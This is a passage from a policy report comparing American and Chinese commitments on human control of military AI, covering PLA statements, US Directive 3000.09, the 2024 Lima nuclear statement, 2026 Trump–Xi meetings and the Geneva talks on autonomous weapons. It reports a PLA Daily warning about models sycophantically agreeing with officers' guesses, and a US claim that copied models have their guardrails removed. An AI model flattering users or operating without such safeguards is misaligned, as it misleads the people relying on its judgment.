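The United States would not ban the drone either, because its policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But under the directive, the drone would need senior review unless officials obtained a waiver. China's working paper leaves each country to decide on its own measures.

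### Statements since 2022

Chinese officials have since mostly repeated these positions. China's *Working paper* (2025), from November, refers to the earlier papers and adds no rule on human control. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that Li Chijiang, a foreign ministry arms control official, explained China's concept of "human-centered" military AI at the A Coruña summit, whose text China did not endorse. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

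The defence ministry was blunter on 11 March 2026, when a journalist asked its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that Jiang condemned "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and allowing AI to influence war decisions excessively, saying that both erode accountability. AFP's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026) reports that the ministry warned of a future like the one in the *Terminator* films.

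The spokesperson's objection to excessive influence goes further than the position paper's demand for control over weapons, because an officer can approve every attack and still depend too heavily on software that proposes the targets. But the spokesperson was criticising the United States, and did not say how much influence is excessive or announce any limit for the PLA.

Defence Minister Dong Jun was more diplomatic on 16 September 2026 at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing. CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* reports that he asked countries to hold security talks on AI, outer space and the deep sea, and to strengthen risk assessment and rule-making. The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* adds that he was worried about misuse by armed forces. Neither report quotes him on who should be held responsible for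 an attack. His call for talks gives other governments a chance to ask which rules the PLA already follows.

### Is there a Chinese equivalent of the directive?

Kania wrote in 2020 that the PLA had "no known parallel" to Directive 3000.09 and had published no policy on its testing practices. A Chinese counterpart to the directive would have to specify which officials approve an autonomous weapon, list the evidence they need and set standards for testing and training. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick found that the PLA had not released official guidance on its concepts for "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war fought with AI and related technologies.

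Neither finding proves that the PLA has no internal rule. It may have classified regulations, and it could hardly buy and operate armed drones without some procedure for accepting them. The Pentagon also withholds relevant texts, including its revised targeting doctrine and any update to the directive. But a secret rule cannot reassure another government. Foreign readers of the 2023 directive can work out which American weapons are exempt from senior review and who can grant a waiver, and Kania found nothing that would let them do the same for China.

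### What the PLA's newspaper tells its readers

PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that the newspaper repeatedly assures readers in its articles on AI that machines may sort data and draft options, but final authority and the responsibility that goes with it belong to the human commander. This is more precise than the diplomats' "humankind", because a commander is an identifiable person. Lim doubts that the newspaper's promise can last.

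An article of 31 December 2024 argues that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", as quoted in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The Indian newspaper DT Next quotes the same article as saying that "humans plan and AI executes", while people make the final decisions. If the final decision is the order to attack a particular target, a person approves every strike. If it is the decision to adopt a plan, AI could choose the targets while carrying the plan out.

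Other articles in the newspaper call for speed. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) wrote that armed forces took about three days to go from observing to acting in the 1991 Gulf War and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, while drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh did so almost instantaneously. The contributor added that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look dull and slow. An article in PLA Daily (2023) complained that unmanned platforms still had little autonomy and argued that they should carry out orders from crewed ones more independently. Both writers still assumed that people would command, although a machine that can do more after receiving an order leaves fewer decisions to the person who gave it.

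China's defence ministry criticised American use of AI in the war with Iran. Six weeks later, a PLA Daily commentary treated the same war as a turning point and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, as Liu (2026) reported. The two positions are compatible, since a government can want more AI and still insist on human control, as the Pentagon does. But they suggest that the PLA studied the American campaign partly as an example to follow.

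In June 2026 the newspaper discussed "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong. The South China Morning Post quotes its warning that this erodes the quality of command decisions. For example, an officer who already suspects that a building is a weapons store might ask a model about it. The model may simply agree, and the officer would then mistake his own guess for independent confirmation. This practical concern about human judgment is more detailed than anything in the position paper.

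Newspaper articles like these are good evidence of what the military leadership is willing to let officers read, but weaker evidence of what officers have to do, because the articles are not orders.

### What Chinese military researchers write

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to its use. PLA personnel or researchers at its academies wrote 20 of the 59. Most of the others came from arms companies, research organisations and universities.

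Many of the authors feared that insufficiently trustworthy AI might kill civilians, hit friendly forces, or start or escalate a war. They also thought the PLA's technical standards, testing and evaluation were inadequate.

The articles were written in Chinese for other specialists, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners. They are evidence that some people in the Chinese defence establishment care about safe use. But they also suggest that the PLA was weak in testing, one of the areas where the American directive's requirements are strictest.

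Bresnick cautions that the Chinese experts who wrote the articles may not have known about secret programmes, and that censorship may have removed some opinions. Bresnick does not claim that the experts influenced the PLA. Because open criticism of the armed forces can damage a Chinese expert's career, Bresnick also treated some recommendations for the future as signs of a present weakness, and this inference will sometimes be wrong. The newest articles date from 2022, before the PLA could use today's language models.

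Other researchers have studied how PLA writers expect AI to change command. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) found that they assumed shared decision-making by AI and human officers would become the norm in future wars. An article from the US National Defense University's publisher (NDU Press, January 2025) describes AI's role growing in phases. At first, a commander might ask a model about similar wars in the past. Later, models would write plans for reconnaissance, firing and even whole operations. The division of work would then no longer be "humans plan and AI executes", and a commander's final authority would consist of approving a plan that a model had written. These are forecasts by individual writers, not evidence that the PLA has adopted such a system.

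### Procurement records and fielded weapons

Procurement notices show more directly what PLA units want. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. These are a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which carries about 25,000 a day, but they cover only purchases that the buyers made public. Research from military institutions covers many uses for such models, and some pilot projects have begun.

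The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and the Chinese defence industry have probably bought generative AI for intelligence work. Its evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek in this way includes a contractor's claim to have supplied a model for analysing public sources, though contractors have reason to exaggerate. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times said it was unclear which models the PLA uses.

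None of this shows how an officer must treat a model's output. A notice that required a tool to keep records of its reasoning, or to flag doubtful targets, would be better evidence of oversight than the name of the model. A notice is also only a request, and the unit may never have received the product or used it in an operation.

China's weapons are also hard to classify. In 2020 Kania listed armed drones such as the GJ-1 and GJ-2, underwater vehicles, and older tanks that the PLA had reportedly converted to run by remote control or with some autonomy. The PLA's dictionary defines an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition, although several had comparable functions.

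That finding is six years old, and China has continued to invest. In March 2026, officials named "intelligentization" as a priority in the defence budget for the first time, though Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator, said in *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读* (Guo, 2026) that this work had only just begun. In June, the South China Morning Post reported that the Chinese armed forces acknowledge using AI on several weapon platforms.

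Kania warns that nobody can judge a weapon's autonomy from its appearance. A drone that waits for a remote operator's order may look the same as one that attacks by itself, so footage of parades and exercises cannot show whether a person or the weapon decides to attack. Combat would provide better evidence, but China has not fought a major war since 1979.

In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East and advertising them as fully autonomous, including for targeted strikes. The advertisements may have exaggerated, and exported drones do not show how the PLA itself fights. If the advertisements were accurate, the sales would be hard to reconcile with the 2021 position paper in which China asked countries to limit the spread of risky military AI.

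### The American charge of "little regard"

Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 accuses America's competitors of using military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The White House text names no country and cites no evidence, though China is presumably one of the competitors. The accusation also covers intelligence work and civil liberties, so proof that China uses AI to watch its citizens could support it without showing how the PLA chooses targets.

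Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was more specific at a Senate hearing that May. In The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he says China copies American models through "distillation", training one model on the outputs of another, and then removes the guardrails that prevent a model from helping with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. CNA reports that Beijing rejects American accusations that its companies steal capabilities this way. Removing the guardrails would be dangerous, but it would not show that Chinese commanders let software decide whom to attack.

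American officials also cite the threat from competitors as a reason to change their own rules. Michael told the senators that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries might be able to do. The Congressional Research Service reports that defence officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine also mentions adversaries' progress when it predicts fully autonomous systems. A claim that might lead the United States to relax its oversight needs better support than one unsourced sentence.

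Public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the accusation against China. The five-trait ban is so narrow that it would restrict almost nothing, and Chinese experts themselves have criticised the PLA's testing. Both points support the accusation, while the newspaper's insistence on the commander's authority and the researchers' fear of untrustworthy systems count against it. No public record shows how PLA officers use AI to prepare or approve an attack. There is good evidence for the more modest claim that China has shown the public far less of its oversight than the United States has.

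The American record would not pass a strict test either. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) describes the Pentagon inspector general's review of the department's programme for reducing civilian harm. The programme had lost staff, funding for its data platform had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. A critic could say this shows little regard for oversight. The public knows about these failures because an American inspector reported them. Without similar reports from China, the lack of known failures there is weak evidence that none have occurred.

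Better evidence may exist in secret. The memorandum orders the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on threatening foreign uses of AI and foreign AI policies. It also directs the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies, but does not require anyone to publish them.

### How Chinese scholars reply

Three months before the memorandum, Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, made a similar accusation against the United States in a China Daily interview, *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* (Yang, 2026). Jiang argued that language models are not predictable, stable or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons. Jiang also said that the American push to build AI into the armed forces could conflict with international law and set off an arms race, and that states should agree on "red lines". Jiang's argument about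 reliability applies just as much to a PLA unit that buys a tool based on DeepSeek.

Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a commentary on the memorandum, presents it as an instruction to adopt AI faster and notes that Trump rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, written at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao attributes American suspicion to China's rise and points to Washington's stated aim of "winning the AI race". Rivalry may well explain why the White House made the charge without evidence, but it does not show that the charge is false.

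Experts from both countries have also disagreed about vocabulary. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that in unofficial talks on a shared glossary, the Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control" more concretely, while the American side did not use the term. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". A glossary entry would not bind Chinese officers, but it could help the two governments ask each other clearer questions.

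American and Chinese officials may soon have a better place to ask each other these questions. In May 2026 the two countries' presidents agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In that dialogue, American officials could ask who in the PLA approves an autonomous weapon, and Chinese officials could ask for the new version of Directive 3000.09.

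### The five questions, side by side

| Question | China's published positions | US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable? | "Human" as the final bearer of responsibility. PLA Daily names the commander, but not in a binding text. | Officials in named posts approve most new autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators have a duty of care. |
| What must that person do before the use of force? | Keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and train operators. No duty to approve each attack. | Take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Weapons must allow appropriate human judgment and pass realistic tests. No duty to approve each attack. |
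| Whom does the commitment bind? | Nobody in law. China addresses all countries, and the demand for control covers weapons only. | The Department of Defense. On an ordinary reading, stand-alone targeting software falls outside it. |
| Who checks? | Each country checks itself. China names no inspector and reveals little about its legal reviews. | Other officials in the same department. |
| What follows a breach? | An "accountability mechanism" that China has not described. | Officials can withhold approval, and soldiers face ordinary military discipline. Victims have no way to complain. |

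The first row does not show that the two armed forces organize command differently. An American unit has one commander, whereas a PLA commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a Party committee makes major decisions collectively. "The commander is responsible" may therefore identify one person less clearly in China than in the United States. A published Chinese rule would need to specify whether the commander alone can approve an AI-assisted attack, and whether the commissar and the committee would also be responsible for it.

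China has the stronger commitment on two points. Its demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time is stricter than anything in the American directive, although China has softened it to a duty to make efforts to ensure this. Its duty to review new weapons comes from a treaty, while the American reviews rest on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. The directive is much stronger on procedure, because it sets out what particular officials must examine before they allow a weapon into service. That advantage depends on the 2023 text. If the Pentagon replaces it and keeps the new version secret, foreign governments will have to take American procedures on trust, as they do China's.

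## The 2024 US–China statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Most of what China has published on military AI is advice to all countries, but here Xi took a joint position with Biden. The statement covered only one decision, which neither country seemed about to automate.

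### Two accounts of one meeting

Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the presidents signed no joint text. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official English version of the Chinese account, published by China's Ministry of Commerce as *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), has "stressed" instead of "affirmed", followed by the same words.

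The Chinese-language report by the Xinhua journalists Han and Yang ends a long sentence about AI governance with the nuclear clause, which translates roughly as "the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control". The word for "human" is again *renlei*, humankind, and neither government named an office or a rank.

The accounts differ more in what surrounds the nuclear sentence:

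| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Address its risks, improve safety and cooperation, promote AI for good | Improve cooperation, promote AI for good |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision to use them | The same |

China's silence on military AI is odd, because two months earlier, at the Seoul summit, the head of its delegation had called for "prudent and responsible" behaviour. But other governments can hold the two countries only to the sentence that both published.

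That sentence is a loosely worded political commitment, because affirming "the need" for something is weaker than undertaking to do it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, nonetheless called it an agreement and the first such statement the two countries had made. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he wanted to start with a basic principle.

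China had declined the Seoul text, which contained a nuclear clause, so a reporter asked Sullivan whether China had changed its mind. He left that for China to explain. But the Seoul clause was broader, so China may have accepted in November only the part it had never objected to.

### From warning to launch

A leader's decision to use nuclear weapons comes in the middle of a longer process. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, and analysts judge whether a signal is real. Officers brief the leader and present options, usually drawn from target plans that others wrote long before. After the leader decides, crews check that the order is genuine and launch the weapons. The Lima sentence clearly covers the leader's decision, but AI could contribute to every other step without breaching it.

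A false alarm from 1983 shows why those steps matter. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether it was an attack. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

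Suppose that software combines the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, "attack, 96 per cent", and drafts a list of responses. The president has a few minutes, sees no reason to doubt the number and orders retaliation. This would start a nuclear war over a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds, but both countries would have kept to the Lima statement because a human controlled the decision.

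Petrov could doubt the warning because he saw the pieces of evidence separately and noticed that they did not fit together. Software that merges the evidence can hide such a mismatch, and automation bias makes people less likely to look for one. These risks don't justify keeping AI out of warning systems altogether, because a good model might identify the reflection before any officer did and give a leader more time. The danger comes from relying on the model without a second source of evidence that is independent of it.

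China may come under more time pressure. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* cites a Pentagon forecast that China would probably keep much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030. A country that can launch quickly has more opportunity to act on a false alarm.

The sentence also doesn't cover what a weapon does after launch. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to cross an ocean without a crew. A person could order its launch and still leave much of the voyage to its software.

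### What the other nuclear states have promised

The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise. In a 2022 paper for the conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they committed to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warning and analysis before a decision, and "executing" includes the work of the launch crews. Under that wording, a government would have to show that people took part in producing the 96 per cent assessment as well as in acting on it. But the three governments did not define "critical", and an analyst who forwards a model's output arguably counts as human involvement.

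Britain also made a national commitment in 2022, when its defence ministry promised to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The promise requires control by political leaders but allows a good deal of AI at the levels below them.

In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three countries' pledge. China did so in part six months later, leaving out the pledge's words "informing and executing", but Russia has not. Its nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised three days after the Lima meeting, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but contains no commitment on AI.

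Russia also inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, designed to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. By most accounts, leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the general staff, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. Whether those officers would exercise "human control over the decision" is debatable. They could refuse to launch, but they would be relying on the system's indication that war had begun and that no superiors were left to consult.

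The remaining nuclear states have rules about who can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but no comparable rules on AI. India allows only its civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation, and Pakistan assigns the decision to a command authority under the prime minister. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea's position is the most worrying because a 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command but also orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" may mean that officers would follow standing orders, but the law does not rule out a launch by machine.

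### American rules since Lima

Three weeks before the Lima meeting, Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). A framework that the White House issued with it barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. This ordered agencies to keep the promise that the three allies had made in 2022. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* attributes the prohibition to the memorandum rather than the framework.

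Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in June 2026 through NSPM-11, his own memorandum on AI and national security. This cancelled the prohibition in the framework, a published order that would have been an obstacle to officials who wanted to automate part of the warning process. Classified procedures for nuclear command may contain the same rule, and nothing suggests that Trump wants a machine to launch missiles.

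The defence act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed a month after Lima, still applies. It sets a US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. This means a launch must require a person to act, and must not result from silence or a lost connection. The policy also protects the checking of messages from the command authorities. It does not expressly protect the analysis behind the decision, so the rescission weakened the written safeguards most at that stage, which is where Petrov stopped the false alarm.

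The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write part of this policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Three Democrats and a Republican had proposed this idea in 2023. A president could not cancel such a ban with a memorandum. However, the ban would cover little more than the Lima sentence. The committee did not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

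### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance Trump would carry the agreement forward. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and neither government appears to have repeated the Lima statement after any of the meetings.

Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they could reaffirm the 2024 statement and perhaps go further. On AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a separate "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. Trump said he had also raised nuclear arms control, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that Chinese statements did not affirm his claims.

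At the September summit in Washington, the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Either arrangement might help an officer with a doubtful missile warning, if someone responded within minutes and the other side believed the response. Xi said at the White House that AI development should always be under human control. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

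Bessent made the broadest claim after the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two countries had agreed that a person must take part before either launches any "major military operation". A nuclear attack is a major military operation, so this agreement would include the Lima commitment and extend it to conventional war.

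Bessent's version is also weaker than the Lima statement in one respect, because a human can be "involved" in an operation without controlling the decision to start it, for instance by reading out a recommendation. He did not define "major", a word that could exclude a drone strike on a single building, but in the same interview he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which would include that strike.

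China's account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The reported remark is a recommendation and doesn't mention military operations or nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Until China confirms Bessent's wording, the Lima sentence is better evidence of what Beijing accepts, because Beijing published it.

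The two governments can agree on a common text when they want one. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a short declaration. According to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026), the three published versions differed mainly in the order of names. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) contains the old formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI. The three presidents missed an obvious opportunity to bring Russia into the Lima commitment. The promised dialogue could still cover AI, though The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it has no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

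Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

### The five questions

1. *Who is answerable?* The Lima statement makes "humans" responsible for the decision. In the United States that means the president, who alone can order a nuclear attack. China did not identify the person or body that decides.

2. *What must that person do before the use of force?* Control the decision. Neither president promised that a leader would see the raw evidence, have a minimum time to think or get a second opinion from a source that does not use AI.

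3. *Whom does the commitment bind?* It binds the United States and China politically and nobody in law. Trump has neither renounced nor clearly reaffirmed it. It applies to the nuclear decision alone, so it has no bearing on the conventional strikes in which armed forces already use AI.

4. *Who checks?* Nobody does, and checking would be unusually hard. A satellite can count missile silos, but a command centre looks the same whatever software it runs, and an update can change that software overnight. Inspectors who read the code would learn how to disrupt the other country's nuclear forces, so neither government is likely to let them in. Intelligence agencies may not fill the gap either. The Soviet Union had Perimeter in service for years before the Western public learned of it.

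Even without inspections, each side could describe the steps at which a person must act, explain how its officers handled past false alarms, and demonstrate the procedure on a mock-up with invented data. Chatham House proposes that either side share its analysis of particular systems, including AI, and let the other correct its assumptions. A government could lie in such an exchange, but it would have to keep its story consistent when specialists questioned it. The new AI dialogue would be a natural place to try this if the officials in charge of nuclear forces took part.

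5. *What follows a breach?* The statement provides for no penalty. If one country discovered that the other had automated its launch decision, its likeliest response would be to put its own forces on higher alert, which would make a false alarm more dangerous for both.

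## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have argued in Geneva for more than a decade about the decision of what to attack, which some weapons can already make. Biden and Xi's agreement in Lima covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither leader was about to give to a machine. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 members include the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and Britain. India and Israel have endorsed none of the summit texts on military AI, and Russia took little or no part in those summits, but all three have accepted the main documents from Geneva.

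### A treaty that any member can block

Countries adopted the convention in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Protocols attached to it set the rules for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but that no protocol specifically prohibits or restricts them. Supporters of a treaty want to add a protocol that does.

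The members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them objects. They agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 but could not agree on a landmine ban. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that frustrated governments eventually left the UN process and wrote the Ottawa Convention, which the United States never ratified.

One state's objection can also delay the proceedings. The members hold a Review Conference every five years, and the latest opened on 16 November 2026. Russia refused to accept the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state supported the demand, but the session had to adjourn.

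Because decisions are made by consensus, any text the members adopt has the agreement of the states most likely to build these weapons, and critics of the large military powers can quote it back to them. Reaching consensus usually requires vague wording, however.

### The principle of 2019

In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because people cannot transfer accountability to machines. This applies throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. Under another, states should operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

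Suppose an officer sends a small armed drone to patrol a road for two hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. The drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills the driver. The principle rules out the excuse that the drone made the decision, but it doesn't settle whether the officer should have watched the video, ordered a shorter patrol or asked how often the software makes that mistake. It also leaves open whether a court should blame the officer, the engineers or whoever approved the drone for service.

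The United States, Russia and China could each accept the principle and still launch that drone. American reviewers might decide that choosing the road and the time limit involved an "appropriate" level of judgment. Russia holds that each state should choose its own methods of control. China's narrow ban on weapons with five traits would not cover the drone as long as an operator could recall it.

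The principle also assumes that somebody can fairly be held responsible for what a weapon does. The philosophers Matthias and Sparrow disputed this, arguing that nobody may be fairly to blame when a machine is sufficiently unpredictable. Governments answered that somebody must be responsible. This is a sensible rule for an army, but it does not help the officer understand the drone any better. For the rule to be fair, states would also have to ensure that people in the chain of command understand their weapons well enough to answer for them. Since 2019, the talks have largely been about how much of this understanding to require.

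### The expert group's text

A group of governmental experts met for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Its task was to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report creates no legal obligations, and Portugal's delegate reminded the others the day before the adoption that they were not negotiating a treaty.

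Defining an autonomous weapon took years. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December working draft, defines it as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This wording could cover networks that link targeting software directly to a launcher. The American directive does not discuss such networks.

On the last day, in den Bosch put his reading of the definition on record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on the system's purpose or main function. He said the exception for a "specific group of targets" applies when the people carrying out an attack have picked out a particular formation, but that a weapon is autonomous if they name only a category and leave the system to find members of it.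 The directive distinguishes a formation of tanks from a model of tank in the same way.

A week later, In den Bosch summarised the rest at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text requires control and human judgment to comply with the law that applies in armed conflict, and it specifies how people exercise them. Italy's delegate added that people may do so "directly or indirectly". An officer who sets the drone's road, target type and time limit probably exercises indirect control, so this requirement is close to the American standard and falls well short of requiring a human in the loop.

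Before agreeing to the text, Turkey's delegate spelled out the narrowest reading of it, saying that references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Another state might read them more strictly, but it would have difficulty claiming that everyone had agreed to its reading.

The text also requires that the use and expected effects of a weapon "can be understood" in different circumstances. In the 3 September transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch says he chose this wording because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. A weapon might therefore meet the requirement because its engineers can explain it, even if the officer who launches it cannot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's "tracing" condition would also be met if an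 engineer understands the system and can fairly be blamed. But an officer deciding whether to send the drone down a busy road needs to understand it too.

The group agreed less on accountability. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the group in March, Stop Killer Robots welcomed a passage in the draft under which responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Armenia's delegate was pleased that the 3 September draft still included a responsible human chain of command and control. In den Bosch told the Review Conference's preparatory meeting that the final report has measures on both responsibility and accountability. But France's delegate listed how to implement accountability in practice among the subjects the experts still had to work out. Accepting the text does not commit an army to any particular way of investigating the tractor driver's death.

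The group's mandate covered only autonomous weapons, so the text sets no general duty to review targets that decision-support software proposes. The text would not apply to an officer who approved the shelter strike that Scharf and Bazzy describe.

### Did American and Russian lawyers weaken the text?

After the September session, Kenneth Roth, a former executive director of Human Rights Watch, wrote in *AI weapons systems are already here* that lawyers sent by Presidents Trump and Putin "teamed up" to water down the report, and that they weakened a provision requiring humans to review targets developed by AI before a strike. A headline in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul similarly accused the two countries of weakening rules on the control of autonomous weapons.

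The changes between drafts show that the text did become weaker. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report. The Red Cross's analysis of the first, in den Bosch's presentation of the second and delegates' descriptions of the third allow a comparison:

| Subject | 7 July | 3 September | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment and control | A requirement with four specific measures | Reworded as a compromise | Requirement kept, but Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying it in practice |
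| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | The chair defended disputed terms and added explanations | References removed |
| Development and manufacture | A paragraph covering manufacturing, among other things | Paragraph removed | No references to design or development |

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written that August, had urged states to keep the four measures on human control as detailed as they were. Human Rights Watch (2026) described one element of that paragraph as oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a human could assess whether the use of force was legal. This element is the closest the drafts come to the provision Roth describes. It is weaker than a duty to review every target, since a chain of command could assess the legality of a whole two-hour patrol before the drone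 took off. A duty to approve each target would also have required a human in the loop, which many of the states at the talks did not support.

The evidence on who was responsible is less complete. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that certain states, "including Russia and the United States", insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria's delegate complained that a few unnamed delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. In den Bosch had moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting on the evening of 3 September. The public transcripts don't show which government asked for which words at that meeting, or whether the Americans and Russians worked together.

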